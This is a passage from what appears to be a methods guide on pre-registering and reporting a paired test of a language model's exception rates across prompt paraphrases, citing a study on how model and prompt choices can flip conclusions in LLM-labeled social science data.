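Before the main run, the tester writes down how she will analyze the data:

- The main result is the average of the 53 paired differences, with a two-sided paired t-test at the 5% level.
- An offer of store credit counts as a refusal.
- A call that returns an error gets one repeat, and she reports the number of missing responses for each customer.
- She drops no paraphrase after seeing its exception rate.
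- Any comparison of other occupations is exploratory, or she corrects for it in advance.

Messing cites a study in which Baumann and colleagues used language models to redo 37 data-labeling tasks from published social science studies. They varied the model and prompt, then tested hypotheses on the resulting labels. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion for 31% of the hypotheses. Someone acting in bad faith could have reversed the direction of 68% of the significant effects by choosing a suitable combination of model and prompt.

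The plan should also state how she will interpret a nonsignificant result. If the measured difference is 2 points with an interval from −5 to 9, the test has ruled out the 10-point difference the shop cares about. If the interval runs from −4 to 16, which can happen when τ is larger than planned, a 10-point difference is still possible and she needs more paraphrases.

#### What to report

Other researchers can repeat or reinterpret the test only if they know what the tester ran. Her report should include the model version, the interface, the dates and all settings. It should also include the judge's exact version, the full text of every paraphrase with both exception rates, the values of W and K, and the estimate of τ. The next tester can use that estimate to plan a test without a separate pilot if the model and prompts are similar enough.
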